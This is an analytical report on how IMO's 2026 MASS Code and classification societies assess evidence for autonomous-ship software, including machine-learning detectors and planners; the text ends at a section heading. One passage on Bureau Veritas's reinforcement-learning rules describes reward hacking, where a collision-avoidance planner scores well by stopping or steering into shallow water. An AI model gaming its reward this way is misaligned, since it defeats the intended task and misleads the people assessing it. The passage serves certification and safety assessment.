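DNV also adapted its general qualification procedure, DNV-RP-A203, to software. *Qualification of New Technology* (2011), an earlier edition, contains a separate process for software in Appendix D. A separate process makes sense because the main procedure requires a physical cause for each failure mode, and a software fault originates in a requirement, a line of code or a setting. DNV's public summary of the current edition does not mention software, so it is unclear whether that edition still includes the appendix. A buyer whose contract relies on the appendix should check the edition.

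For ordinary ships, the more important document is IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), known as Unified Requirement E22, which divides systems into three categories. IACS members apply the latest version to new ships contracted from July 2024.

| Category | What a failure could cause | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | No danger | Entertainment, fuel monitoring |
| II | Danger eventually | Machinery alarms, fuel treatment |
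| III | Danger or catastrophe immediately | Steering and propulsion control, DP of classes 2 and 3 |

Societies do not normally review category I systems. E22 assigns categories only by the consequences of failure and has no equivalent of DNV's novelty rating, so a learned steering controller would fall into the same category as a conventional one. E22 excludes systems governed by statutory regulations, including the navigation systems required by SOLAS, so it is unclear how much of an autonomous ship's collision-avoidance software it would cover.

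For categories II and III, the supplier must work under a recognised quality standard such as ISO 9001, with a quality system that covers areas including staff competence, code verification, version numbering and change control. The supplier also submits a description of the system for approval, including a list of failures and how the system responds to each. The supplier itself then tests the software. The society approves the programmes for the factory and onboard tests and sends a surveyor to watch both.

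IACS says most of these requirements concern "the way of working". They produce process evidence, which shows that competent people followed a sound procedure. The witnessed tests produce performance evidence, which shows what the finished system did. But the factory test covers only a "representative selection" of the supplier's own tests, and the society sees the software test reports only if it asks. E22 does not require the society to read the code, and it sets no maximum failure rate.

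Other documents from the period describe a similar approach. ABS's *Guide for Integrated Software Quality Management (ISQM)* (2011) offers an optional notation based on a process for developing and maintaining software. Oil IT Journal's *DNV rolls out ‘user friendly’ version of software standard* describes a DNV standard that also covers quality assurance processes.

Societies had a good reason to rely on process. Skjetne and Sørensen estimate that a supply vessel's control systems have 1,500 to 3,000 inputs and outputs. Even 1,500 on-off signals would have far more combinations than anyone could test, so an assessor needs another reason to trust the system in untested situations. But process evidence is only indirect. A supplier can follow every procedure and still deliver a program that crashes when someone opens a particular screen.

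### What depends on a readable specification and code

The calculation that required 230 copies of a component does not apply to software, because running the same test on 230 copies of a program mostly gives the same result 230 times. To learn more, the maker has to vary the test conditions. A fault can also affect every vessel with the same program. IMCA's *Dynamic positioning (DP) system failure* (2011) reports that after an incident on one vessel, its operator had to modify the DP software on several others.

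Confidence in dynamic positioning (DP) software came from the development process, tests with injected faults, and redundancy. Of the three, the development process depends most on readable material, because a reviewer needs a written requirement and code to compare with it. When a screen crashes the computer, a programmer can find the faulty lines, correct them and see what else uses them. A neural network has no lines of code that correspond to a particular requirement, only weights.

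Fault injection works without readable code, so it is the most promising of these methods for learned controllers. But it still needs a specification of correct behaviour. For DP this is fairly simple, since the vessel should stay within a set distance of a chosen point and raise an alarm if it cannot. Specifying the right manoeuvre for every encounter with another ship is harder. The tester also has to decide which faults to inject, and a description of the software's modes and limits helps with that choice.

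Redundancy can protect against broken hardware without any knowledge of the code, as long as the system can detect the failure. A second computer helps with a software mistake only if it runs a sufficiently different program. IMO calls for position references that work on different principles, but not for different software on the duplicate computers. It also requires manual thruster controls, so the operator is often the backup for a software mistake.

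Skjetne and Sørensen report that the industry had long treated control systems as not very critical because a competent crew could take over. They argue that this reasoning no longer held for operations in which a failure left the crew too little time to react. In 1999 a vessel was leaving the Gullfaks A platform in the North Sea when its thrusters drove it towards the platform, although the operator had set a position further away. The captain took manual control, but the vessel's mast hit the platform and fell on the deck.

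## What does the 2026 international code for autonomous ships require?

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The code sets out how flag administrations should certify cargo ships whose captain may be in an office ashore. On the vessel at Gullfaks, by contrast, the captain was on the bridge and could take the controls. A classification society has to apply the code when it issues the certificate on a state's behalf.

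### Scope and timetable

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory, so member states can try it out first (IMO, 2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS. For now, nearly every provision uses the word "should", though a flag administration can make any provision a condition of the certificate.

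The Code excludes passenger ships, so it would not cover an autonomous ferry. It also excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft, but IMO invites governments to apply it to cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. The Code applies to individual functions, so it can cover a fully crewed ship's autonomous navigation system alone. It applies only where the flag administration considers the existing conventions impracticable or insufficient.

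The mandatory version is supposed to draw on an "experience-building phase", in which states report how the voluntary Code works in practice. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for this phase, and the committee invited proposals for its next session, MSC 112. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists that session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of early December the committee has not settled what data states should collect. Several delegations consider the timetable unrealistic and suggest 2036 for entry into force.

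### The five steps to approval

The approval process follows the main principles of an older IMO circular, MSC.1/Circ.1455, which gives guidelines for approving "alternatives and equivalents". An owner who uses this route to depart from a prescriptive convention rule has to show that the alternative is at least as safe. An autonomous ship may depart from many rules at once, because so many were written for ships with somebody on the bridge. IMO therefore asks the "submitter" (whoever seeks approval) to list every departure in a regulatory gap analysis and justify each one.

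The first step is preliminary design development. The submitter writes the concept of operations, outlines the design and carries out a high-level risk assessment to find the functions most critical to safety. The submitter also drafts an approval basis, which contains the requirements the ship must eventually meet. The approval basis serves much the same purpose as the qualification basis in DNV's procedure.

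Preliminary design approval, the second step, involves the most paperwork. The submitter assesses the risks of every function that autonomy or remote operation affects, and describes how people and software will divide the tasks in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. By the end of this step, the design should be clear enough for the parties to set testable performance criteria. The submitter then writes a verification and validation plan, which should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, the system's reaction to faults, and the fallback states, much as HIL tests do for dynamic positioning.

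In the third step, the submitter carries out the plan. IMO recommends simulations or model tests before tests of the full ship, but adds that simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". It does not specify how much of either to do.

The fourth step is final approval, in which the submitter summarises why the departures from the rules are equivalent and declares that the ship meets the approval basis. After an initial survey, the flag administration or a recognised organisation issues a MASS Safety Certificate. An attached record lists the ship's limits, its fallback states and the departures the administration has authorised. A remote operations centre, from which people ashore run some or all of a ship's functions, needs its own certificate for each ship it operates.

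The fifth step is operation. The administration can attach conditions, and the submitter must repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment if a change alters the concept of operations. IMO also calls for additional surveys after major modifications, including some software updates.

The risk assessment goes further than the single-fault analysis that IMO uses for dynamic positioning. It should also consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and "systemic" hazards, which come from design flaws or unforeseen interactions. This could catch cases like the drilling ship whose computer rejected all its position references at once, although no part was broken. One suggested method is STPA, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which analysts look for unsafe commands as well as broken components.

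The steps can overlap, and IMO expects the approval basis to change significantly, including in response to test results. Such changes are reasonable for a new kind of ship, but they would also allow a submitter who misses a target to propose an easier one. The main protection against this is that the flag administration has to agree to the evaluation criteria and approve the test plan.

IMO's model certificate states that the ship's autonomous or remotely operated functions "have been demonstrated to be safe". This is a stronger claim than a class certificate makes, since IACS denies that a class certificate is a warranty of safety. A society that signs IMO's form for a flag state is therefore making a claim it avoids under its own rules.

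### Operating while still under test

A submitter may need time at sea to gather the evidence required for a full certificate, so IMO allows a provisional one. It lets the ship start operating during the third step, before the full-scale test. By then the submitter must have tested the individual systems, and the administration must have accepted any simulation results and approved the updated design documents. The administration limits the provisional certificate to a stated period and area, based on the submitter's proposal. IMO also wants extra safeguards during the tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. For example, a company could keep a crew on board a ship that it eventually wants to run without one.

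IMO sets no maximum period for provisional certificates, and it does not require a ship to cover a minimum distance or have a minimum number of encounters with other ships before receiving a full certificate. It also does not prohibit the ship from carrying paying cargo in the meantime. A developer could therefore collect a large amount of evidence about a learned controller under a provisional certificate, or very little, depending on the plan the administration approved.

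IMO reports that before the Code was adopted, the committee also noted doubts about whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. The final text assigns this task to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the government of the flag state. A test in another country's waters may still need that country's cooperation. One delegation stressed its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

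### From design domain to contingency plan

IMO sets out in chapter 8 what should happen as conditions worsen. Suppose the small cargo ship carries containers along a coast with nobody on board, while a master and a remote operator monitor it from a centre ashore. Its camera-based ferry detector has an operational design domain of daylight with visibility of more than two nautical miles.

The operational envelope covers the whole ship, including the route, weather limits, traffic, data links, and the division of work between people and software. In this example, the envelope lets the ship continue in fog at reduced speed, using radar, as long as a remote operator is supervising.

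The ship leaves port in clear weather, with every system inside its domain. Fog later cuts visibility to one mile, which puts the ferry detector outside its domain. The ship is now in what IMO calls a degraded state, but it slows down, relies on radar and stays within its envelope.

Then the data links all fail. IMO wants connectivity to survive any single failure, so this takes at least two faults. Without a supervisor the ship may not continue in fog, so it has left its envelope and must enter a fallback state. Its designers have already chosen one, in which the ship moves clear of the traffic lane, stops and holds its position. IMO wants designers to assess the risks of each fallback state and make the response testable, and some ships will need more than one independent fallback state. A ship should also notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but this one cannot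 do so until a link returns.

Finally, a thruster fails and the ship drifts towards shallow water. It can no longer hold its position, so it has gone beyond its fallback state, and the contingency plan applies. The ship drops anchor automatically, and staff ashore, who have noticed the loss of contact, call a tug. If the ship had left its envelope without reaching a fallback state, IMO would call its condition an unsafe state.

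IMO does not use these terms quite consistently. In the chapter on system design, "fallback state" means continuing at reduced performance, which would normally be a degraded state under chapter 8. Submitters would benefit from defining the term in their own documents.

The sequence depends on the ship detecting that something is wrong. IMO wants each autonomous system to detect whether it is within its design domain. This is feasible for fog, because instruments can measure visibility. But a trained detector might miss a ferry with an unusual shape on a clear day. Every measured condition would be inside the domain, so the ship would not enter a degraded or fallback state.

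### Human oversight and navigation

IMO defines a MASS as a ship that can to some degree operate independently of people, but its code still requires a good deal of human involvement. Every ship must have a human master, who may be ashore only if no one is on board. The crew or remote operators must be able to supervise the system, interpret its outputs and override it. They should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, with "ample time" to understand the situation first.

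These clauses leave little room for an unsupervised ship. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, describes a shift from early ideas about fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported operation. Kei is a vice president at ABS, which sells certification for such ships, but the text of the Code supports this description. Under the Code, a society therefore has to assess the learned controller together with the people who supervise it, though whether those people could take over in time is a separate problem.

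IMO requires autonomous ships to comply with the COLREGs and gives them no privileges over conventional ships. The navigation system may not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. Decisions to alter course or speed should be "timely" and within safe operating limits, and avoiding one collision should not create another intolerable risk. If the system fails, the crew or operators need another way to operate the ship safely. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

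IMO also wants the navigation system to make its information and analysis of the surroundings accessible when needed. A separate ferry detector can do this by marking the ferry on a screen. This would be harder with a single network that turns sensor data directly into rudder commands, because it need not produce a list of nearby ships for an operator to check.

### The software principles

Chapter 10 contains eight principles for software: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and the prevention of unintended bias. Under proportionality, for example, software needs an explicit design domain and should not be used beyond the concept of operations. Accountability means an auditor can trace the software to the organisation responsible for it. The principle on bias is a single sentence, and IMO does not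 explain what bias would mean for a ship. One plausible case is a detector that recognises large steel ships much better than small wooden fishing boats.

Explainability is the hardest principle for a learned controller to meet. IMO wants software to be "transparent and explainable at all stages of its operational life", including in every decision it makes. On a strict reading, the developer must be able to explain why a neural network turned to starboard at a given moment. Researchers can estimate which inputs influenced a network's output, but these estimates can be incomplete or wrong, so the strict reading could exclude most learned controllers.

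IMO's next sentence suggests an easier test. It describes the aim as giving relevant personnel an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and design procedures. A developer could meet this with good records of the training data and development process, even if nobody could explain why the ship made a particular turn. This is probably the better reading, because it fits the Code's technology-neutral purpose. But it makes explainability another form of evidence about the development process, and a well-documented network can still fail to detect the ferry.

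IMO suggests that applicants use software quality standards to show that they follow the principles. Its list includes IACS's E22, even though E22 excludes the navigation systems that SOLAS requires. The list contains no standard specifically for machine learning.

### No machine learning and few numbers

IMO's press release describes the Code as supporting "AI-enabled" ships, but the Code itself never mentions artificial intelligence, machine learning or neural networks, and it uses "training" only to refer to people. The same provisions apply to learned and hand-written controllers. A submitter has no explicit duty to tell the administration that a component is learned, although the required design documents should normally show this.

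The Code also contains no numerical safety criterion. Its basic criterion is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", and the other provisions that resemble pass marks are just as open to interpretation. One of the Code's few firm figures is the minimum time operators must keep logged data, which is 30 days.

| Subject | IMO's wording | What the parties still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
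| Overall safety | "expected of a conventional ship" | Which ships to compare, and by what measure |
| Collision avoidance | "timely" | How early the ship must act |
| Human takeover | "ample time" | How many seconds or minutes |
| Traffic limit | No more than "X" ships within six nautical miles | The value of X |
| Intolerable risk | "neither be negligible nor tolerable" | What probability of harm is tolerable |

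The word "expected" could refer either to the accident record of existing ships or to the safety a ship would achieve if its crew followed every rule. The second standard is stricter because real crews make mistakes, and both are difficult to measure.

The code's footnotes refer to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems that sets bands of permitted failure rates. These bands could supply numerical requirements, but IMO does not say which one a navigation system should meet.

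A society that certifies a learned controller under the Code therefore has to take its acceptance criteria from outside the Code. It has to decide how much training data is enough, which encounters to test and how many failures to accept, and the flag administration has to agree. Two administrations could reach different answers about identical ships. The disagreement would become apparent if an owner moved a ship to another flag, because the old certificate would lapse and the new administration would have to be "fully satisfied" before issuing another.

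### Why IMO left the evidence open

IMO had good reasons to avoid detailed rules. Too few autonomous ships are in service yet to base them on. A rule written for today's cameras or neural networks could soon be out of date, or block a safer design. The Code's objectives include avoiding unintended barriers to new technology, and delegations raised the same concern, according to IMO's committee report.

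One objection is that IMO has left the hardest question to the flag administrations, many of which are poorly placed to answer it. The committee also heard that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. A country that delegates the work to a classification society still has to judge whether the society is competent. In the meantime, a developer could look for the administration that requires the least evidence.

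The lack of experience justifies leaving out a universal failure rate, since any figure chosen in 2026 would have been largely a guess. That lack does not explain why IMO left out rules about evidence. IMO could have required every submitter to state a target failure rate, show how much confidence the tests provide, and disclose which components are learned. None of these rules would favour a particular technology, and the resulting figures could have been compared during the experience-building phase.

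## What evidence do the societies now ask for from autonomous and machine-learning systems?

Because the MASS Code sets so few pass criteria, how much an owner has to prove depends largely on the classification society. DNV, ABS and the Japanese society ClassNK have published rules or guidelines for autonomous ships. DNV and Bureau Veritas have also issued separate guidance on machine learning, while ABS covers both subjects in one document.

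### DNV's notations for autonomous ships

DNV launched its Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) class notations in December 2024, and owners have been able to use them since 1 January 2025. The notations cover navigation, engineering, operations and safety. Each also records the degree of autonomy and whether people control the function on board, off the ship, or both. If the small cargo ship chose its own course while an operator watched from shore, its notation would show navigation, "supervised autonomy" and off-ship control. Under supervised autonomy, the system acts without needing approval, but the operator sees its planned actions in real time and can stop it.

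DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* explains that the notations combine functional requirements with a risk-based process. The requirements are broad. For example, a ship must be able to respond to abnormal events. The process, which has one procedure for ships and another for equipment, comes from DNV-CG-0264, a guideline DNV first published in 2018.

The procedure for ships is called concept qualification and covers ideas that conflict with existing regulations and therefore need the flag administration's approval. DNV reviews the concept of operations, the owner's approach to safety, design and maintenance, the verification and validation plans, and the test reports. Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, received the first statement of compliance with the guideline, according to Offshore Energy.

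System qualification covers a piece of technology, such as the ferry detector. DNV assesses its safety, performance, reliability, availability and maintainability. A developer can obtain a type approval by qualifying the detector independently of any ship, or a product certificate by qualifying it as part of one ship's concept. DNV considers autonomous vessels and systems too varied for a single evaluation method, so the tests depend heavily on each project's plan.

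The 2021 edition of DNV's guideline *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* covers four types of operation. In one, software supports an officer on the bridge. In the other three, people ashore take over the navigational or engineering watch. None of the four involves a ship choosing its own course without a watchkeeper, so the developer of a learned planner would have to rely mainly on the general process.

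For AROS, DNV requires safety equal to or better than that of a conventional ship. DNV engineer Are Jørgensen points out that people cause many accidents but also stop small incidents from becoming catastrophes. A fair comparison would therefore have to include the accidents that crews prevent, which accident records mostly leave out.

Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work for DNV, acknowledge that earlier case-by-case qualification led to "inconsistent interpretations of safety expectations". They present AROS as a way to reduce this inconsistency, partly because developers could reuse technology they have already qualified. But they say the industry still needs more quantitative performance measures and more standardised tests. Reuse would need particular care with a learned detector, because a camera mounted higher on another ship would show it the same ferry from a different angle.

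DNV's explanation of AROS does not mention machine learning, which the society covers in a separate recommended practice. The two subjects were already separate in 2022, when Murray, Rødseth and colleagues examined DNV's guideline and Bureau Veritas's 2019 guidelines for autonomous shipping (NI641) in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*. They found that neither addressed artificial intelligence in detail. DNV also had guidance on data-driven models, but they found nothing in it that connected those models to the approval of ships.

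### ABS's requirements

ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) makes that connection. Autonomy notations are generally voluntary, but ABS requires its notation for any ship it classes that has a permanently installed autonomous or remote control function. ABS considers fully autonomous, unmanned ships case by case.

The applicant submits a description of the function, the concept of operations, a risk assessment, and programmes for tests, later surveys and changes. ABS also requires new technology to go through its general qualification procedure. The applicant then finds the function's risk level from a table that combines the consequences of a failure, in much the same three categories as IACS's E22, with how people supervise the function. The risk level determines much of the remaining evidence required.

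| Supervision | No danger | Danger eventually | Danger immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| On board, continuous | Low | Low | Low |
| On board, periodic or as needed | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Remote only, continuous | Medium | Medium | High |
| Remote only, periodic or as needed | Medium | High | High |

Suppose the cargo ship has a learned planner for avoiding collisions. A failure could cause immediate danger, but the planner's risk level is low if an officer on board supervises it continuously. The level rises to high if the officer moves ashore. At the low level, ABS accepts either simulation or physical tests of the software, whereas it requires both at the medium and high levels. ABS also applies its category II software requirements at the low level, rather than those for category III, and its ordinary ship rules still apply as a minimum.

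The ratings make sense if the officer can reliably correct the planner's mistakes. Skjetne and Sørensen criticised the same assumption in dynamic positioning, where some failures left the crew too little time to react. The risk levels in the table also don't depend on novelty or on whether the software is learned, so a neural network and a hand-written planner receive the same level.

ABS covers learned components in a separate section on "data analytics", its term for machine learning, data mining and statistics. At every risk level, the developer must document where the data came from, how good it is, and how it was split between training and testing. The developer must also set acceptance criteria in advance and report the results against them. ABS suggests no values for these criteria.

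ABS requires the training and test data to be independent but to have similar statistical properties. Independence prevents the network from scoring well by memorising the answers. But because the two sets are similar, the score applies only to conditions like those in the training data. If neither set contains a ferry at dusk, for example, the score doesn't show how the network would handle one.

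The developer must also submit the final trained parameters, which for a neural network are its weights. A network may have millions of weights, and a reviewer could not work out from them how the ship will behave. They could still help a surveyor confirm that the network on board is the one the developer tested.

At medium risk, ABS also asks for version records, a plan for monitoring the model's performance, and alarms for the operator. At high risk, the developer must also assess the risks of using the model, test it in simulations that are "as comprehensive as possible", and run trials that include damaged sensors. ABS's general list of documents includes the risk assessment for every learned component, but the detailed section requires it only at high risk, so an applicant with a low-risk function should ask ABS which applies.

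ABS acknowledges that simulation and trials cannot cover every condition a learned model may meet, so it requires a "model operation envelope" for high-risk functions. The envelope sets limits on the surroundings, the input data, and the decisions that count as reasonable. If the model goes outside it, the system must alert the operator and act, for example by handing over control. Murray and colleagues had proposed something similar, arguing that nobody can guarantee a model's performance in every situation and that systems should instead detect when they reach their limits.

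Limits on decisions are a useful addition to limits on weather and visibility. For instance, a simple program could block the planner from turning towards a ferry, whatever the reason for the turn. But the program needs the ferry's position, and if it gets that from the same detector as the planner, it will miss the same ferries.

Testing starts with individual systems, continues with combinations of them, and ends with the complete function. A surveyor attends the tests that ABS selects. The final tests must cover every scenario in the concept of operations and check whether the systems affect one another in unintended ways. They must also include unlikely failures that could do great harm. ABS accepts hardware-in-the-loop tests and other simulations for some of this testing. The operator must be able to take back control throughout.

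The Maritime Executive's *ABS publishes leading whitepaper on human readiness levels for the industry* describes a proposal to collect more evidence about operators. Human readiness levels would supplement technology readiness levels and cover factors such as workload, training and how easily people can interpret the display. ABS lists AI decision support as one application.

### ClassNK's guidelines

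ClassNK's *Guidelines for Automated/Autonomous Operation on ships* (2020) covers the design, development, installation and in-service maintenance of autonomous systems. The society revised the guidelines in 2025. According to the Autonomous Ship Conference's *Introduction to the ClassNK guidelines for autonomous navigation systems* (2025), a new annex contains detailed requirements for navigation systems and describes how to evaluate their basic functions in simulation. It groups these evaluations by function, such as manoeuvring control.

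Sea and Job's *ClassNK awards first technology qualification statement* describes an earlier case, involving software that predicts the movements of nearby ships and plans a route around them. ClassNK evaluated the software's novelty, assessed the risks, and reviewed simulation tests before issuing the statement. This is much like the procedure for hardware, but with simulation instead of tests on physical copies.

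### Bureau Veritas's guidance on machine learning

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025) covers the learned component in more detail and lists 18 documents for the applicant to submit.

| Subject | Documents |
|---|---|
| Operation | Operational context; functional analysis; human oversight and automation; roles and responsibilities |
| Risk | Risk assessment; mitigation layers; bias assessment; impact assessment; plans for reassessment |
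| Data | Collection; preprocessing |
| Model | Design; evaluation |
| Complete system | Validation; technical environment; implementation |
| Service | Monitoring; maintenance |

The work falls to a "provider", who develops the system, and a "deployer", who adapts and operates it. One company can fill both roles. Bureau Veritas asks applicants to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a data supplier who also helps to evaluate the model, and suggests an independent team as a remedy.

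The applicant must state how much the system does by itself. On the society's scale, a system at A0 takes no action and one at A1 only gives advice. At A2 it needs the operator's approval for each decision. At A3 it acts without approval but always informs the operator, and at A4 it informs the operator only in an emergency. A second scale describes human oversight, from H1, where a person starts every action, to H4, where people intervene only after an incident.

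The scales are not easy to apply. One of Bureau Veritas's examples places a system that recommends maintenance at A0, although its definitions put recommendations at A1. At H4, the level with the least human oversight, operators have no control over the system. Yet Bureau Veritas says elsewhere that operators should be able to halt or override the system at any time, which, taken strictly, rules out H4.

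For each dataset, the applicant records the source, size, age, earlier processing and known gaps. In one example, Bureau Veritas describes 50,000 labelled images for detecting vessels and obstacles, mostly taken in daylight. An assessor who reads this knows to ask for tests at dusk. Recording a gap does not fix it, however, and Bureau Veritas asks only that training data represent real conditions "as far as possible". It sets no minimum amount of data and cautions that more data does not necessarily improve a model.

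The provider then evaluates the model on eight aspects, including performance, robustness, security and explainability. For each, the provider chooses a measure, explains why it suits the task, and sets an acceptable score. The deployer then validates the complete system on real operating data. Validation includes trials under expected conditions, tests of the fallback states, and checks that operators can stop the system. In Bureau Veritas's example, the controls must respond within one second.

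### What the example scores mean

Bureau Veritas gives scores for an imaginary image-recognition model to show how to fill in an evaluation report. The thresholds are examples, not limits for real systems. The society can question or reject the criteria an applicant proposes, and it says a maximum error rate of 0.3 might not be good enough.

| Measure | Example threshold | Example scores |
|---|---|---|
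| Accuracy | At least 0.90 | Training 0.92, testing 0.905, validation 0.918 |
| Overlap between predicted and true outlines | Mean of at least 0.75 | Mean 0.77, minimum 0.69 |
| Accuracy under adversarial perturbation | At least 0.85 | Mean 0.88, minimum 0.83 |
| Accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs | At least 0.80 | Mean 0.82, minimum 0.76 |

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, calculated to mislead the network. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data, such as a night image given to a network trained on daylight images.

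In the last three rows, the mean passes but the minimum is below the threshold. Only the threshold for outlines is explicitly applied to the mean. Bureau Veritas does not explain whether the minimum is for one batch of images, one type of vessel, one kind of weather or something else. If the 0.76 came from night images, the model would get about one in four of them wrong, and the better average would be of little benefit to a ship that sailed mostly at night. An applicant could avoid this problem by setting a threshold for each important condition.

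A system can also score high accuracy while making the errors that matter most. If 95 percent of the test images show empty sea, a detector that never reports a ship would be right 95 percent of the time and would pass the 0.90 threshold. Developers can use other measures, such as the share of real ships that the detector finds. Bureau Veritas requires a justification for each measure, which gives an assessor grounds to object.

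The example report does not give the number of test images. The test score of 0.905 is only just above the threshold, so the number matters. With 1,000 independent images, the accuracy that the developer could claim at 90 percent confidence would be about

0.905 − 1.28 × √(0.905 × 0.095 / 1,000) = 0.893

which is below 0.90. The developer would need more than 5,600 images with the same score to support the claim. Successive frames from one video are not independent, so an hour of film of the same ferry would count for far less than its number of frames.

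The two robustness scores depend on choices that the example leaves out. The adversarial test uses the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which changes every pixel by a small amount in the direction that most increases the network's error. A score of 0.88 could be impressive or trivial, depending on the size of that change. Attackers can also repeat the step, and a network that withstands one step may fail after several. Accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs depends on which unfamiliar images the developer selects.

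A society would find such scores easier to judge if every developer used the same test images, because otherwise two developers could both report 0.90 after tests of very different difficulty. In 2022, Murray and colleagues wrote that the obstacles to approval included a lack of public maritime benchmark data, standard measures, and agreed categories for objects at sea.

An assessor also cannot convert 0.90 into a collision rate. A camera takes many pictures during an encounter, so one missed frame may do no harm, but the detector could miss an unusually shaped ferry in every frame.

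Bureau Veritas also asks the deployer to monitor performance at sea and set limits that trigger automatic safeguards. Its example log has a maximum error rate of 0.08. Measuring an error rate requires the correct answers, and nobody on a working ship labels the images. The system could compare the camera with the radar, but that would measure how often they agree, and both could miss the same small wooden boat. The evaluation and service figures also conflict. If "error rate" means the share of wrong answers, a model with a test accuracy of 0.905 has an error rate of 0.095 and would trigger the safeguard in normal service.

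### The demands on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a likely way to train a planner, and Bureau Veritas sets extra requirements for it. The provider must describe the training environment, the actions available to the software, and the rewards, and justify the rewards. The system also needs "circuit breakers" and safeguards against reward hacking, in which software earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

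If the developer rewards the cargo ship's planner for keeping away from other vessels, the planner could score well by stopping whenever it detects traffic, or by leaving the shipping lane for shallow water. Asking the developer to justify the rewards could expose such problems before training begins. The society does not define "circuit breaker" among its terms, but the obvious meaning is a mechanism that cuts off the software when it crosses a set limit.

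Some common measures of performance would not detect reward hacking. Bureau Veritas lists total reward and average reward among its example metrics for decision-making models. If the reward is faulty, a planner that exploits the fault scores highly on both. An assessor would need separate measures, such as the closest distance to another ship or the number of COLREGs breaches. Bureau Veritas gives no worked example for a planner, so its guidance is least specific about the component that chooses the ship's course.

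While the software is in service, the deployer must log its actions and rewards, set boundaries for "safe exploration", and limit the number of novel actions. These provisions suit software that keeps experimenting after installation. A developer can also train a planner in a simulator and then freeze its weights, which stops it from experimenting. Murray and colleagues considered learning during operation unrealistic for vehicles that need safety certification, because the system would gradually become different from the one the society had approved.

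Bureau Veritas nevertheless asks for a qualified human expert to supervise every reinforcement-learning agent continuously, even if its weights are frozen. This would be expensive for a company that hoped to reduce its crew, and it is hard to reconcile with A4, where the system informs the operator only in an emergency.

### What Bureau Veritas leaves out

The Bureau Veritas guidance excludes language models, so it would not cover an assistant that interprets radio messages from other ships. It also excludes hand-written rule-based AI, cybersecurity (which has its own rules), and uses that the European Union's AI Act prohibits.

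The exclusion of how learned components are integrated into larger systems matters more for an autonomous ship. The ferry detector could meet every criterion and the planner could still misuse its output. For example, the detector might report a ferry with 60 percent confidence, and the planner might ignore anything below 70 percent. The deployer must test compatibility with the wider system, but the society offers no method for showing that the combination is safe.

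### DNV's claims and evidence

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) covers the whole system and is not specific to ships. It provides a framework for working out requirements case by case and then showing that the system meets them. It excludes assurance of the developer's organisation, including its management systems and work processes. IACS's E22 relies heavily on evidence about these, so a society could reasonably use the two documents together.

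Hafver (2025) explains the method in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a set of DNV slides. The developer starts with a claim, such as "the system is safe", and supports it with narrower claims, evidence and stated assumptions. Engineers call such an argument a safety case when it aims to show that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

One claim might be that the cargo ship keeps clear of ferries crossing from starboard in daylight. This depends on the detector finding the ferry early enough, the planner choosing a suitable turn, and the ship completing the turn in time. Different companies may supply these parts. Each company's argument forms an "assurance module", and "assurance contracts" keep the modules consistent. If the planner's maker assumes the detector finds ferries at two miles, but the detector's maker has shown this only at one mile, the contract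 should reveal the mismatch. DNV therefore has a method for the integration problem, which Bureau Veritas leaves out.

The method makes assumptions visible, but an assessor still has to decide how much evidence each claim needs. Hafver states that developers can achieve trustworthy AI by meeting the requirements the process sets for AI components, their use and the collection of evidence. That holds only if the requirements, which differ from case to case, are strict enough. Lenient requirements would let a developer base a well-organized argument on a weak test.

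DNV (2026) announced a position paper in March that extends the same approach. The paper recommends modelling the whole system, including its users and surroundings, dividing the risks into manageable parts, linking claims to evidence, and updating the assurance throughout the system's life. DNV argues that existing methods from safety-critical industries are a robust starting point, but that assuring a system once is not enough because AI is not a fixed, predictable component. A network with frozen weights is fixed, but its surroundings change and developers usually update it.

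In the summary of *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, DNV calls this "a new paradigm". It supports its case with decades of experience in shipping, energy and other infrastructure, most of which must have been with conventional technology. The paper is therefore better read as a proposal than as evidence that the method works for learned controllers.

### Which texts bind

A society's guidance can become binding if a contract, a class rule or a flag administration requires it. ABS separates its "Requirements", which are mandatory for class, from its "Guides", which set conditions for optional notations. For concepts that depart from the conventions, DNV describes itself as a third-party verifier supporting the flag administration.

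| Text | Main evidence | Treatment of learned components | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV: AROS, with DNV-CG-0264 | Concept of operations, verification plans, test reports | In a separate document, DNV-RP-0671 | Conditions for a notation; DNV-CG-0264 is a guideline |
| ABS: Requirements | Risk level, risk assessment, simulation and physical tests | Separate section, with more evidence at higher risk levels | Mandatory for ABS-classed ships with these functions |
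| ClassNK: guidelines | Evidence for design, installation and maintenance; simulation of navigation functions | Navigation evaluations arranged by function | Guidelines |
| Bureau Veritas: NI692 | 18 documents on operation, risk, data, model, system and service | Whole document, with extra demands on reinforcement learning | Guidance |
| DNV: DNV-RP-0671 | Claims linked to evidence and assumptions | Whole document | Recommended practice |

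## Which autonomous systems have been approved, and on what evidence?

The societies leave most pass marks to each project, so their strictness depends on what they accept in practice. Outsiders mostly have to judge that from press releases, which usually name the guideline a society applied but rarely give test results.

### Genbu and the MEGURI2040 ships

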